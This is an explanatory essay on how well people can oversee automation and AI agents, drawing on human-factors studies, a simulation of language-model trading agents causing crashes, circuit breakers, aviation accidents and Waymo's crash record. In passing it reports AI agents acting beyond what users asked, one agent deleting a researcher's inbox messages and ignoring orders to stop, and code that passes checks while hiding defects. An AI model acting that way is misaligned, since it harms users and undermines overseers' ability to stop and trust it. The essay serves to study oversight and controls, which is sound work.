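In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments in which people worked with different amounts of automation, on tasks such as air traffic control and monitoring an industrial process. Within each experiment, they ranked a system as more automated if it handled more stages of the work (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) or gave people less control within a stage.

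They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, for each outcome. Tau is +1 if more automation always went with a better outcome, −1 if it always went with a worse one, and 0 if there was no consistent pattern.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| People's awareness of what is going on | 11 | −0.29 |

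All three averages are statistically significant (p < 0.05). More automation tended to improve routine work but make people worse at taking over from it. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* calls this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The paper adds that people who take over can be slower or less accurate than people who never had automated help.

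The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. Tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for manual work after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues therefore recommend that people keep some part in choosing actions wherever a manual takeover matters. Software that recommends an action for a person to approve already selects the action, so requiring approval for everything may not keep people fit to take over.

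However, the figure of −0.90 seems to rest on only two of the six experiments, because the others didn't measure manual performance after a breakdown. Members of the same team ran both experiments. The meta-analysis also ranked results by whether differences were statistically significant, because few of the experiments reported how large they were. The ranking therefore shows how consistently performance gets worse, but not how much worse it gets or how many seconds a person needs to take over.

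Most of the participants were students. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They share Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Their objection makes the numbers a poor guide to how operators in a particular control room would perform, but it doesn't suggest that those operators would find a takeover easier.

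### People supervising AI agents

In those takeover tests the automation broke down completely, so people knew they had to act. An AI agent can also fail while appearing to succeed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct and sometimes failed an automatic check. In a third of the tasks, it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

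Participants caught 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Tasks where they caught the defect took an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had failed visibly in the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is a rough estimate. Feedback may have helped more. After participants saw how their first three solutions had really performed, detection rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain some of the increase.

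Advanced programmers also caught more of the hidden defects than beginners did (57% versus 17%), but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this holds outside programming, a bank needs supervisors who can do the payments work themselves, and Bainbridge expected supervisors to lose that skill.

Better displays seem to save time without preventing many errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking a web-browsing agent. In one task from the first study, people working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved,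 and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, a second left these decisions to an AI model, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money.

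The group with rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions. Case-by-case approval blocked 20 percentage points more, and the AI reviewer 14.5 points more. The rules worked badly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then usually approved the action when asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the group with rules. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, since unrequested actions aren't always unwelcome. But even the people who judged every action let about 40% of the unrequested ones through.

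Reviewers also disagree about which actions are dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), several reviewers judged which of 125 agent actions were risky. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A firm whose reviewers disagree this much can't expect them to apply a safety standard consistently.

Outside the laboratory, many people stop reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or inadequate review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, which spares people hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often approval works.

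More encouragingly, experienced users may learn when to pay attention. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI company Anthropic found that these users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most oversight experiments use artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people supervise AI in real work.

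### Too many actions to approve

Even an attentive reviewer needs time to check each decision. If a bank's agents make 60,000 payments an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check one, the bank needs 500 people working continuously to check them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review, and notes that the problem grows with the number of agents.

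In *Agents of change*, a late-June speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) judged that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". She said existing rules weren't written with autonomous agents in mind. She also raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

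Members of a group of firms and experts that advises UK regulators took a similar view that month, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). They said that firms rely widely on human approval, although it may not be practical everywhere, and suggested more wargaming (exercises that simulate how a system could fail).

Even if Breeden is right, people could still approve some actions. The Financial Stability Board asks firms to decide which actions need approval. Five people could check 1% of the bank's payments, but software would have to select that 1%, and a harmful payment among the other 99% would go through unchecked.

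*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people have to supervise agents while they run, because no test beforehand can cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. This argument and Breeden's can both be right, in which case something has to contain the damage while people work out what has gone wrong.

Telling an agent to be careful isn't enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent then began deleting messages from her inbox and ignored her orders to stop. A hard limit, such as a bank's refusal to process any transfer above £1,000, works whether or not the agent has understood the instruction, because a mechanism outside the agent enforces it.

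### A simulated crash, with and without limits

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) present FARSIGHT, a framework for judging how well trading agents withstand market stress and attacks. They applied it to 15 academic designs for agents built on language models. No design included a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. In the seven designs that came with code, no code outside the model enforced a limit on losses or holdings.

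These are research prototypes whose code can't place real orders. A firm that connected one to a market would have to go through a broker, and US rules require brokers to block orders above preset credit or capital limits. But the requirement doesn't guarantee that a broker's limits will work, and the SEC found that Knight Capital had violated it.

Wang and Saxena then measured the possible effects of the missing controls. They tested three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares in 108 market situations and saw each situation three times. Half the situations included an unsourced headline claiming that the SEC was investigating the company. After this headline, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding. Without it, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek usually sold after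 a large fall if it was already losing money.

The models also traded on fake news from past hoaxes. All three sold everything after reading a version of the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Gemini mostly ignored a false 2013 news report about Barack Obama, but it sold in 96% of cases when the researchers replaced his name with "the President", apparently because it had memorized the original hoax and was not evaluating the claim itself.

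Hundreds of simulated agents then followed these measured decisions in a market for one share with a true value of $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, because one popular design takes at least that long. Other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar by which the price was too low. Steady selling therefore lowers the price until these buyers can keep up:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

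Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second, which gives a fall of about $2.50, compared with 2.6% in the simulation. Selling 220,000 shares over five minutes means selling 733 a second, which gives a fall of about $9.20, matching the simulation's 9.2%. Wang and Saxena chose this larger sale to resemble the Flash Crash.

Together, 400 agents hold 120,000 shares, the same number as in the smaller sale. But after the fake headline, each agent sold its shares in one order, and all the orders arrived within one four-minute cycle. The price fell by about 9.6%. It fell by at least 5% in every run with 400 agents, whichever model they used, but in only 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents.

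Agents could also worsen a crash that somebody else had started, though how much depended on the model. A group of 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3% because they sold once they were losing money. With Gemini the fall reached 10.8%, and with Luna, the third model, it stayed at 9.2%.

Wang and Saxena tested four controls:

- The US exchange pause stops trading for five minutes if the price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5% from its recent average.
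- Source checking lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.
- Hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it trading once it has lost 3%.
- An automatic halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute.

The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | After the fake headline | After the large sale |
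|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Source checking | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause never started in the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the agents' orders arrived over several minutes and the five-minute average fell along with the price. The pause was more useful after the large sale, where it removed about half of the extra fall the agents caused. The automatic halt reacted much sooner. Its threshold was three standard deviations of the price change in a calm minute, probably less than 25 cents on a $100 share, given the simulation's random noise of a cent per second.

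People would have had little time to stop the crash. In a typical run with the headline, the agents' orders arrived after four minutes, and the price hit bottom and recovered within minutes. The programmers who caught hidden defects took almost 11 minutes. The tasks are very different, but a supervisor who needed that long would probably have found the fault only after the crash.

The results depend on buyers who never run out of money or become too afraid to buy, so the price always returns to its true value. In the Flash Crash, buyers disappeared. Wang and Saxena also measured investors' losses against holding the shares, a comparison that favours any control that prevents selling. However, they also tested true bad news that cut the share's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents drove the price about 10% below its new value, whereas with the automatic halt and hard limits it ended within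 0.1% of that value.

The number of agents needed for a crash also depends on their timing and the size of the market. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, only 13% of headline runs crashed with 400 agents, but 97% did with 600. In a market five times as deep, a crash took about 1,500 agents. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the US broker Robinhood has reported, but those 1,500 would all have to trade the same share and make the same decisions.

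When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the fall grew from 17.3% to 35.9%. With the automatic halt and hard limits, it was still 9.2%. This is evidence against the idea that faster agents will steady a system, unless the fast response comes from a simple rule outside the model.

### When limits cause harm

An automatic limit is itself a delegated decision, because someone chooses a threshold in advance and a mechanism then acts on it without further approval. If many firms choose the same threshold, their limits will trigger at the same time.

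The action a limit triggers can matter more than its threshold. Wang and Saxena used hard limits that stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss. When they replaced these with stop-losses, which sell the agent's shares at the same threshold, 400 of 450 shocks made the price fall by more than half. Each round of sales lowered the price enough to trigger more agents' stop-losses. The automatic halt didn't help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

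Freezing agents can also remove buyers. In the loop-gain example with 100 selling and 60 buying agents, a halt that froze all 160 would keep a £1 fall at £1. But if only the buyers' firms had installed the halt, the fall would reach £10, compared with £1.56 with no halt. Wang and Saxena applied their controls to every agent, which a regulator could require but firms wouldn't necessarily do on their own.

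The automatic halt also caused false alarms. In an average calm hour, it froze the 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times for ten minutes each, or 24 minutes in total. A looser threshold of five standard deviations reduced this to 15 minutes and still prevented most of the damage. Even so, a firm whose agents can't work for a quarter of the day will be tempted to switch the halt off.

In some systems, stopping a failure in one place causes harm elsewhere. For example, a limit that blocks a bank's outgoing payments protects that bank from a faulty agent but may leave other banks short of cash.

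### China's circuit breaker of January 2016

A circuit breaker halts all activity in a system when the system crosses a set threshold. China's stock exchanges started using one on 4 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5% from its previous close, and for the day if it moved 7%.

On the first day, the index took more than two hours of trading to fall 5%. After the pause, it took about six minutes to reach 7%, and the market closed. On 7 January, it fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening and reached 7% within about two minutes of reopening, so investors could trade for less than 15 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. Its spokesman said the rule had a "magnet effect", with some investors trading early as the threshold approached.

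The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had described this danger in a theoretical paper in 1994. Suppose an investor wants to sell today. Selling immediately costs her 0.5% compared with waiting an hour, but if the market closes before she sells, she expects to lose 4% by the next morning. She should sell at once if she thinks the chance of a closure is above 0.5/4, or 12.5%. Her sale lowers the price and makes a closure more likely, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell.

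The circuit breaker was not the only cause of the falls, because investors were also worried about weak economic data, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. After regulators suspended the circuit breaker, the Shanghai Composite index still fell by more than 5% on 11 January and more than 6% on 26 January. The speed of the falls after each pause fits the magnet effect, but it could also reflect sell orders that would have built up during the 15 minutes without trading.

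Most trading in China at the time came from individual investors, so the case mainly shows how people behave near a threshold. Agents could calculate the chance of a closure continuously and sell within milliseconds. Owners could instead tell their agents not to sell near a threshold, but each owner would prefer that other people's agents followed that instruction rather than their own.

### Wider gaps and staggered thresholds

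Defenders of circuit breakers can reply that China's thresholds were too close together. Suppose the index moves randomly after a pause, with a standard deviation of 3% over the rest of the day. The chance that it falls another *d* points before the close is about twice the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *d*/3. With China's two-point gap, this chance is about 50%, far above the investor's 12.5%, so she rushes to sell.

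US markets pause for 15 minutes when prices fall 7%, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. After the first pause, the same calculation gives about a 5% chance of reaching the second and almost no chance of closing for the day, so the investor can wait. In March 2020 the US market hit the first threshold on four days and never reached the second. This supports the reply, although the Federal Reserve also took large emergency measures that month.

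Firms can also stagger the limits on individual agents. Suppose 100 agents each have a stop-loss, and each sale lowers the price by 0.05 percentage points. Other investors' selling has already lowered it by 4%.

| Where the stop-losses trigger | Agents that sell | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| All at 3% | 100 | 9% |
| Spread evenly from 3% to 5% | 100 | 9% |
| Spread evenly from 3% to 13% | 20 | 5% |

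Staggering the triggers works only if each sale lowers the price by less than the distance to the next trigger. If 100 triggers are spread between 3% and 5%, that distance is 0.02 percentage points, and every sale sets off more sales. If they are spread between 3% and 13%, it is 0.1 points, and the selling stops. But each firm would prefer its agent to sell first, at 3%, so firms probably won't spread their triggers widely enough unless an exchange or regulator assigns them.

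Limits can also slow agents down instead of stopping them. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, about 90% of headline runs with 200 DeepSeek agents crashed when each agent sold in one order, and none did when each split its sale into four. With 400 agents, every run crashed even when the agents split their sales. A limit on the speed of selling therefore has to account for the number of agents, which no single firm can see.

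A pause helps most when there is a fault for people to find and fix, as there was at Knight Capital. In China there was no such fault to fix during the 15-minute pause, and investors who wanted to sell before it still wanted to sell afterward.

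## What happened in aviation and road transport

In aviation and road transport, software now makes some decisions that people used to make, and authorities count the accidents. Both fields therefore provide better evidence than simulated markets and reports on single failures, which can't show whether delegation reduces total harm over many years. The form of the harm needs separate attention, because vehicles that crash less often may still fail together in new ways.

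### Airline accidents since 1959

Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five by 1969, according to Boeing data cited by the Flight Safety Foundation. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, including turboprop flights, in 2021–2025, or about 0.18 per million.

The number of fatal accidents has also fallen, even though there are more flights. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025 while departures rose by 22%, so there were about half as many fatal accidents (0.4 × 1.22 ≈ 0.49). The 31 fatal accidents of the later decade killed 1,115 people on board. Boeing leaves out the Air India crash of June 2025 because investigators hadn't yet classified its cause. Including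 the 241 people killed on board would raise the decade's death toll by more than a fifth.

Automation can't take the credit for the steepest part of the decline, which came in the 1960s, when jets had fairly simple autopilots. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations by their technology:

| Generation | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights (ten-year average) |
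|---|---|---|
| First, from 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 in 1981 |
| Second, from 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 in 2008 |
| Third, from 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 in 2025 |
| Fourth, from 1988 | Computers between the pilot's controls and the aircraft | 0.04 in 2025 |

Only the last two rates come from the same year, so the other comparisons can't separate the effect of better aircraft from that of better training, engines and traffic control. Even the 2025 comparison is imperfect, because older jets often do different work. Two of the three fatal accidents that Boeing counted in 2025 involved cargo jets more than 30 years old. Airbus also has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights.

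The breakdown by cause is more convincing. The rate of fatal accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground fell by 87% between the second and third generations of aircraft, when terrain warnings arrived. The rate for loss of control in flight fell by 91% between the third and fourth, whose computers normally block commands that would stall the aircraft or roll it too far. General improvements at airlines wouldn't obviously have reduced those types of accidents between those generations.

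Neither technology has much autonomy, however. The terrain warning leaves the decision to the pilots, and the computers set a hard limit on what a person can do. Airbus also credits regulation, safety culture and crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question one another. Engines improved so much that twin-engined jets now routinely cross oceans. These changes overlapped, so the accident record can't show precisely how much automation contributed.

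### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives pilots a last defence if air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. It works through transponders, the radio devices that identify an aircraft and report its altitude.

1. Each aircraft's TCAS unit sends out a radio signal about once a second, and nearby transponders reply. The delay shows how far away the other aircraft is.
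2. The unit divides the distance by the closing speed. Two jets 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 1,000 knots have 36 seconds until they meet.
3. If the time is short and the altitudes are too close, the unit warns the crew about the other aircraft.
4. If the time falls further, usually to between 15 and 35 seconds, the unit tells its crew to climb or descend and tells the other unit which it has chosen.
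5. The other unit has to choose the opposite. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

Every transponder has a different address, so the last rule always produces a decision. The language models that blocked a simulated ambulance had no rule that was guaranteed to do this.

TCAS advises a manoeuvre and the pilot flies it. But airlines train pilots to obey at once, without checking the advice first, so in practice the airlines have delegated the decision to TCAS. On some newer Airbus jets, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre.

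### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the 2004 report by the BFU, the German accident investigator, a controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

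The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, but they had no access to the controller's instructions, and he couldn't see their advisories. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have flown apart. They would probably also have missed each other if neither had carried TCAS, because the Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision and the 757 would presumably have stayed level above it. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller.

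The BFU found that international and national regulations and the operators' manuals had left this possibility open because they were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as a more important protection than TCAS. A similar conflict between TCAS and a controller had nearly caused two Japan Airlines jets to collide in January 2001. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise.

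The controllers' own safeguards had failed too. Engineers working on the Zurich centre's radar and telephone systems had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone lines. One controller was handling two workstations while his colleague rested. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict coming but couldn't reach Zurich by telephone.

One disaster doesn't show that TCAS does more harm than good. Boeing lists a single fatal mid-air collision in 2016–2025, between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025. They were about 300 feet up, and TCAS is designed not to give instructions to climb or descend at that height. Sudden manoeuvres do carry a small risk. In 2025, someone was seriously injured on each of two flights that were responding to TCAS. Nobody can count exactly how many collisions TCAS has prevented.

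### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 report by the French investigator, the BEA, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three of them so that it could survive the failure of one, but all three had the same design and were exposed to the same weather. Their errors were therefore correlated, and the backups did not protect against the ice.

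The autopilot disconnected because the airspeed readings had become unreliable. The computers also switched to a mode that did not protect against a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the nose is too high for the aircraft's speed. The captain was resting, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute, but the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

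A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The warning's design made the stall harder to recognise, because the computer treated its data as invalid and silenced the warning when the measured speed fell very low. If the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again.

Experiments show that people often get worse at manual tasks when software usually does them, but this crew had little practice in the first place. The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying manually at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. When the automation disengaged, they had to perform an unfamiliar task in darkness and turbulence, without the protection they normally relied on.

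However, the BEA studied 13 earlier flights with similar faults, and their crews kept control. Pilots could therefore take over, but not reliably. Better tubes could have prevented the emergency, and Air France had only just started to fit them. Regulators changed both equipment and training requirements, but US airlines had until March 2019 to give every pilot simulator practice in recovering from a full stall.

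### The 737 MAX

When every aircraft of a type has the same faulty design, that design can matter more than a crew's lack of practice. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

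On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The Indonesian investigator, the KNKT, reported in 2019 that a miscalibrated angle-of-attack sensor was reading 21 degrees too high. The false reading caused MCAS, an automated flight-control function, to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed the controls to the first officer. The same fault occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew switched off the motor that MCAS used and landed safely. They didn't mention this in their written report, so the next crew didn't learn about it.

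The KNKT concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. Those assumptions had made it seem acceptable for MCAS to rely on a single sensor, and the system met the certification requirements. Boeing had in effect made the pilots the backup for MCAS, but their manuals and training didn't describe it.

After the crash, analysts at the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal accidents over its life if the design was not changed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a sensor failure set off MCAS again, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded all 387 aircraft worldwide. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

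Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event and never push harder than the pilots could counter with the control column. The first change addresses the faulty input, while the other two limit the damage from unforeseen faults.

By Boeing's count, the 737 MAX has had 0.27 fatal crashes per million departures, over three times the 0.08 of the previous 737 generation. Both figures include only accidents that destroyed the aircraft. The MAX rate is very uncertain because it is based on two crashes, and most of the roughly 7.4 million departures it implies came after the redesign. Even so, the case shows that a newer, more automated aircraft can be less safe than its predecessor while the industry as a whole gets safer.

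The fault was present in every 737 MAX but became dangerous only when a sensor gave a bad reading. The crashes therefore came more than four months apart, which gave regulators a chance to act between them. AI agents that share a model and read the same news may fail at the same time.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat and uses a human benchmark based on police-reported crashes and state mileage data. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death than the human benchmark. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at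 intersections, the largest reduction among the 11 crash types examined.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Rise of the machines*, which they have submitted to a journal. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, rather than for Waymo. US rules made companies report scrapes that few drivers would mention to the police, so the researchers read each crash report and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%.

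The benefit varied greatly between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Waymo supplied the mileage in both studies, and Teoh and colleagues had to judge which crashes to count. They left out freeways, where Waymo carried no driverless passengers at the time.

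The types of crash also changed. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify federal crash reports from all reporting companies and compared them with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also seemed rarer, but this result depended more on the language model's classification.

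Waymo's driverless cars seem to have prevented rear-end crashes without causing more for the people behind them. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle only 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit them, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. A ratio that low could also result from cautious cars shifting crashes onto the drivers behind them, for example by braking suddenly, but Teoh's figures give a similar ratio of 0.15 (9% divided by 60%) even though both kinds of crash became less frequent.

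Some of the apparent drop in injuries comes from cars having nobody inside. About half of the driverless crashes that Jang studied involved an empty car, which accounts for about 42% of the difference in the share of crashes with injuries. Empty cars do reduce injuries, but that reduction isn't due to the software's driving.

Waymo's later figures look even better, though the company calculates them itself. According to EVwire, Waymo claims its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over 220 million miles to March 2026. That is 45 fewer crashes, which implies about three instead of 48. Deaths alone are too rare for a useful comparison. US drivers average roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate there would be fewer than three in 220 million miles.

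### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and Waymo's cars stopped mid-journey across the city. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, describe cars stalled at intersections and blocking main roads. At least one city official said the cars had got in the way of emergency vehicles.

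Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. So many cars asked for help at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and told its cars to park. The company attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the power cut, and doesn't say how many of its cars stalled.

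Such a backlog can form when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If 20 staff each answer one request a minute and 30 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next request will take 10 minutes to reach a staff member. Human taxi drivers would also have slowed down at the dark signals, but they wouldn't all have depended on the same team to tell them to go.

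Staff can help only if the cars can contact them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also affected mobile networks, and that hundreds of frozen cars could be a serious problem after an earthquake or during a fire. Waymo responded with a fleet-wide software update that gives the cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also shifts risk from staff decisions to software that every car shares.

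The harm from the stoppage should be weighed against the crashes that Waymo's cars avoid. EVwire reports that the cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. If the difference of 2.78 crashes per million miles that Teoh and colleagues found still holds, the cars have about 11 fewer crashes a week, or almost 580 a year. One stoppage a year would have to do as much harm as 580 reportable crashes to cancel that benefit. A stoppage during an ordinary power cut is very unlikely to do that much harm, but one that kept ambulances and fire engines from reaching people after a major earthquake might. No amount of ordinary driving can show how the fleet would behave after such an earthquake.

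### Risk compensation

A lower accident rate doesn't reduce total harm if people respond by taking more risks or travelling much further. Economists and psychologists call the first response risk compensation. A driver with better brakes may follow the next car more closely, giving up some of the added safety for speed.

*The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), by the economist Sam Peltzman, makes the best-known case that safety rules can move risk elsewhere. From the late 1960s, US rules required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and other protection. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman used trends from before the rules to predict later deaths, and found that the actual number was about as high as predicted. Part of his data suggested that the rules saved people inside cars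 but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. If he was right, the rules had moved risk from people in cars to pedestrians, whom the devices did not protect.

Later research found much weaker effects. Robert Crandall and John Graham concluded in 1984 that drivers offset some of the benefit of safer cars, but far from all of it. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied US seat belt laws and found that greater belt use reduced deaths. They found no significant evidence that drivers became more dangerous to others.

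Drivers seem more likely to compensate for a safety device when they can feel what it does. In an experiment in Munich, part of a taxi fleet had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver brake hard and still steer. Taxis with and without them had similar accident rates. Observers who didn't know which taxis had the brakes noticed that drivers who had them took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less well. A seat belt doesn't change how a car handles, so drivers have less reason to drive differently.

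Extra use can have the same effect even if nobody drives less carefully. If crashes per mile fall by 68%, total crashes stay the same when total mileage grows to 3.2 times its earlier level (4.06/1.28). Cheap driverless taxis might well increase traffic, partly because they drive around empty, but it is hard to imagine a whole city's traffic growing that much. In aviation, a 60% lower fatal accident rate would have allowed 2.5 times as many flights with the same number of fatal accidents. Departures grew by only 22%, so growth in flying offset little of the recent gain.

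### Halving the distance between cruising aircraft

Aviation authorities have also deliberately given up some safety margin. Aircraft cruising between 29,000 and 41,000 feet used to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically, because older altimeters were less accurate at those heights. After altimeters improved, authorities halved the separation to 1,000 feet over the North Atlantic from 1997, in Europe in 2002 and in US airspace in 2005. This added six cruising levels, so more aircraft could fly and more of them could use an efficient altitude.

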